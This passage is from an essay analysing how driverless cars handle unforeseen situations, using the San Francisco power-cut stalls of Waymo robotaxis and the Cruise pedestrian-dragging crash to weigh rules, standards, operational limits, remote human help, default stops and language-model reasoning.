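SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the scale, partly from figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were operating in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases the vehicle eventually drove on. Someone had to retrieve the vehicle in the other 64 or so cases, which matches the 64 retrievals Waymo reported in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), 62 by its own crews or tow trucks and two by first responders. The city's records suggest that first responders moved at least four.

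One stationary Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo vehicle to let more fire engines in. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, and most of that day's emergency calls were unrelated to robotaxis. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative says that its vehicles obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

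### What a cautious stop costs when many vehicles make it

When a single vehicle waits half a minute at a dark junction for a second opinion, the wait is sensible and causes little disruption. Delays grow sharply once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten assistants cover the area and each check takes a minute, so they can answer ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, most vehicles wait only briefly. At fifteen, the queue grows by five vehicles a minute. After twenty minutes it holds a hundred vehicles, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes.

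Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants may therefore have to free the vehicles in the queue in a particular order, which is difficult if their software handles each one as a separate case.

Simultaneous breakdowns also delay recovery. Suppose a company has eight crews and each needs half an hour to remove a vehicle. If 64 vehicles break down on 64 different days, they block the road for 32 hours in total. If all 64 stop at the same moment, each crew has eight to remove, the last ones wait four hours, and the total is 144 hours. A designer who compares stopping in the lane with driving on to a refuge, and takes *T*, the time a vehicle stands still, from isolated breakdowns, will greatly underestimate the harm of stopping in the lane during a citywide emergency.

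### Words with unclear edges

The stopping principle did not clearly apply to the power cut. It begins "when a fault occurs", but the vehicles were working normally and the fault was in the city's electricity supply. They were also still within their operational design domain (ODD), since Waymo had designed them to cross junctions with dark signals. They were pausing in the middle of the driving task, and no principle limited how long a pause could last.

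The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in 1958 why general words leave gaps. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. The word "fault" clearly covers a failed camera, but it is unclear whether it covers a traffic light that has gone dark.

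A longer definition would settle more cases but still leave some unclear. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have never considered. Nobody has had to choose between the children's fun and the other visitors' peace until someone brings an electric toy car to the park. Similarly, before the power cut, few people had needed to decide how long an ambulance would have to be delayed to justify a vehicle crossing a junction when it was slightly less certain that crossing was safe.

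The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that a rule can fail even in its core cases, where its wording plainly applies. He asked whether Hart's rule would stop people from mounting a World War II military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but excluding it would not serve the rule's purpose. The Cruise crash is closer to Fuller's example than to Hart's. The rule "After a minor collision, leave the traffic lane" plainly applied to the situation as the software had classified it, but following the rule defeated its purpose. Clearer wording would not have helped, because the classification was also wrong.

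### Precise rules and broad standards

In law, a rule is a precise instruction, such as a limit of 50 km/h, and a standard is a general one, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the work they require in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to settle the details in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply, because someone has to decide what it requires in each case. Rules are therefore worth the effort for situations that recur often, and standards suit those that are rare and varied.

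A large driverless fleet meets rare situations regularly, so precise rules are worth writing for much rarer events than they would be for human drivers. A fleet also cannot wait for a court to interpret a standard. Its vehicles have to act when they reach a junction, so a programmer, a remote assistant or the software has to interpret the standard first.

Waymo's vehicles had a precise rule for dark traffic signals, but they could still ask a human to judge whether crossing was the safest choice. Such checks suit rare events, but during the power outage on 20 December vehicles requested them thousands of times. Waymo has since moved towards relying on the rule. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's director of product management explains that the company can now tell the fleet about a regional outage, so vehicles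 need not ask for help at dark signals.

This change is sensible, but the new rule is also unclear in some cases. Police officers directed traffic at some of the dark junctions, and a vehicle that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive off when an officer is signalling it to wait.

### Narrowing the operational design domain

A company can narrow the ODD to try to keep its vehicles out of situations they cannot handle. This would have done little to prevent the Cruise crash. The vehicle was travelling below the speed limit on an ordinary city street, and an ODD that excluded pedestrians and other traffic would exclude the whole city. Narrowing the ODD also cannot keep a vehicle out of the seconds after a collision, because the collision has already happened.

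A power cut is easier to exclude from the operational design domain (ODD), since a company can suspend its service in the affected district, but getting the vehicles out is difficult. If hundreds of vehicles are in the district when it is excluded, they all need somewhere to stop at once, and the rule against driving outside the ODD adds to the obstruction. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and directed its vehicles to pull over and park so that it could bring them back in waves, but the city received most of its reports about them between 6 and 8 p.m.

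A narrower operational design domain (ODD) helps more if it takes effect before the vehicles arrive. San Francisco already sends companies messages asking them to avoid the area around a fire. City officials want these messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at a hearing in March 2026, KQED reported.

An ODD usually describes the conditions around a single vehicle. The power cut suggests that it should also cover the number of vehicles. A company could limit its fleet in each district to what its assistants and recovery crews can handle if every vehicle there needs help on the same evening. Similarly, San Francisco has asked for compulsory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Koopman goes further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after a failure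 in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the vehicles would cope with an earthquake.

### Asking a remote human

A remote assistant could probably have prevented the dragging. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected to the vehicle within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps. By then the vehicle was already pulling over, because it had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman thinks a short wait for remote help is justified after any collision, even if it holds up traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen a quick pullover because people had criticised its vehicles for blocking streets.

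Remote staff can supply facts that the software lacks, but this helps only if the company has decided who needs to hear them. That evening, the assistants reported the crash as minor. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. The assistants knew about the dragging, but Cruise's managers learned of it only in the early hours of the morning, when an engineer looked through the data.

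In the power cut, requests for human help caused the delay. Waymo told the city's hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. That is enough when vehicles run into difficulty independently, since few will need help in the same minute. But a blackout, earthquake or snowstorm gives hundreds of vehicles the same problem at once. It may also cut the mobile network, which would leave vehicles unable to reach an operator.

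Fisher and colleagues describe the usual expectation that a human takes responsibility when an autonomous system meets a situation outside its scope. This assumes that a human is available. One improvement would be for vehicles to ask only when the answer might change what they do. If assistants approve nearly every crossing, most of the checks can be removed. Another improvement would be a deadline. A vehicle might ask, wait twenty seconds, and then cross when its sensors show a clear junction. This adds a little risk at each crossing but keeps traffic moving.

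From July 2026, California law requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. That would have saved the dispatchers a great deal of time on hold. However, the city's fire department reports that an operator who answers promptly is sometimes still unable to move the vehicle, and that its crews then have to move it themselves.

### Stopping by default

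The simplest remedy is a rule to stop when in doubt, but it suits only one of the two events. The Cruise vehicle should have stayed where it was, whereas the Waymo vehicles should have kept moving, or at least cleared the junctions.

The two cases differ in who is exposed to harm. After a collision with a person, moving the vehicle could cause immediate and irreversible harm, while standing still for another minute on a slow street usually adds little danger. At a dark junction with a clear view, crossing carefully carries little risk, while the harm from standing there grows by the minute and falls on people further away. A better default would therefore be to stay put after any contact with a person until somebody has located them, and to put a time limit on any other stop in a live lane.

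Even this rule has exceptions. A vehicle that hits someone on a railway crossing cannot wait for long, and neither can one whose battery has caught fire with passengers inside. Each exception can be written as another rule, but Hart's argument applies to those rules too.

Smith extends his argument about Level 4 to vehicles waiting for remote help. If a system simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. In that case, a company that relied on such pauses could not use a Level 4 classification to justify offering rides without a driver.

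Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, propose making the default more reliable by giving it its own controller. Much as in Hasuo's safety architecture, learned driving software would hand control to a verified fallback controller when the estimated safety margin became too small. The proposal has no test results yet. In the Cruise crash, an estimate that left out the woman would have shown a comfortable margin. In the power cut, hundreds of vehicles might have switched to their fallback controllers at the same time, and each would have needed a place to stop.

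### Reasoning from higher principles

A human driver who has never read a rule about people under cars would still get out and look. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. The other remedies lack this ability to go back to the purpose of a rule.

The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and colleagues have proposed simple principles for how software should drive in exceptional situations. The principles start from the duty of care that road users owe each other. Normally the vehicle obeys traffic law. In an emergency it may break a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line, if this avoids a collision and does not breach its duty of care to anybody else. When another person causes the emergency, the vehicle should do all it can to avoid hitting them, but it may not endanger a third party to do so.

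These principles clearly required the vehicle to brake as hard as it could when the woman landed in the road. It could also have steered through the flexible posts on its right into the cycle lane, if the lane was empty. The principles also forbid the pullover, because a duty of care towards someone who has just been run over rules out driving on. However, the vehicle could have followed them only if its software had registered that she was there.

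The power cut is a harder case for the principles. Each vehicle has a duty of care to the people near it, and a vehicle waiting at a junction seems to breach no duty to anyone in view. But many vehicles waiting at once caused harm, including to an ambulance patient whom none of them could detect.

Large language models might supply some of the common sense that these principles depend on. Their training text contains plenty of evidence that a person who vanishes in front of a car may be underneath it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that writes out its reasoning along with its planned path. On difficult scenes, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. It responds in about 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough for ordinary driving. The Cruise vehicle stood still for only 50 milliseconds, so even with this model it would have needed a rule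 to stay stopped until the model responded.

A more serious weakness is that such models can give convincing explanations of things they have not seen. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models that combine language with images. When the researchers degraded or removed the camera images, the models often still gave plausible answers, apparently based on general knowledge and hints in the question. A model that describes a normal street when it has no picture of the street would be dangerous in the seconds after a collision, when the sensors have their worst view of the person. The Cruise vehicle's left-hand camera showed the woman's legs throughout the dragging, so a model that analysed that image carefully might have stopped the vehicle, while one that relied on what usually happens after a minor side impact would have let it continue.

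Designers can run the language model's suggestions through a separate safety check, as *SanDRA* does. This protects against unsafe suggestions as long as the check has an accurate list of the people nearby. If it uses the same list that is missing the woman, it will approve the pullover too.

In a power cut, a language model could help a vehicle understand an officer's hand signals or a message from the fire department. Waymo's vehicles already had a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so they would not need a language model for that. But each vehicle lacked information about the rest of the fleet, such as how many others were waiting and how long an answer would take. Without that information, hundreds of vehicles running the same model could all make the same cautious decision to stop.
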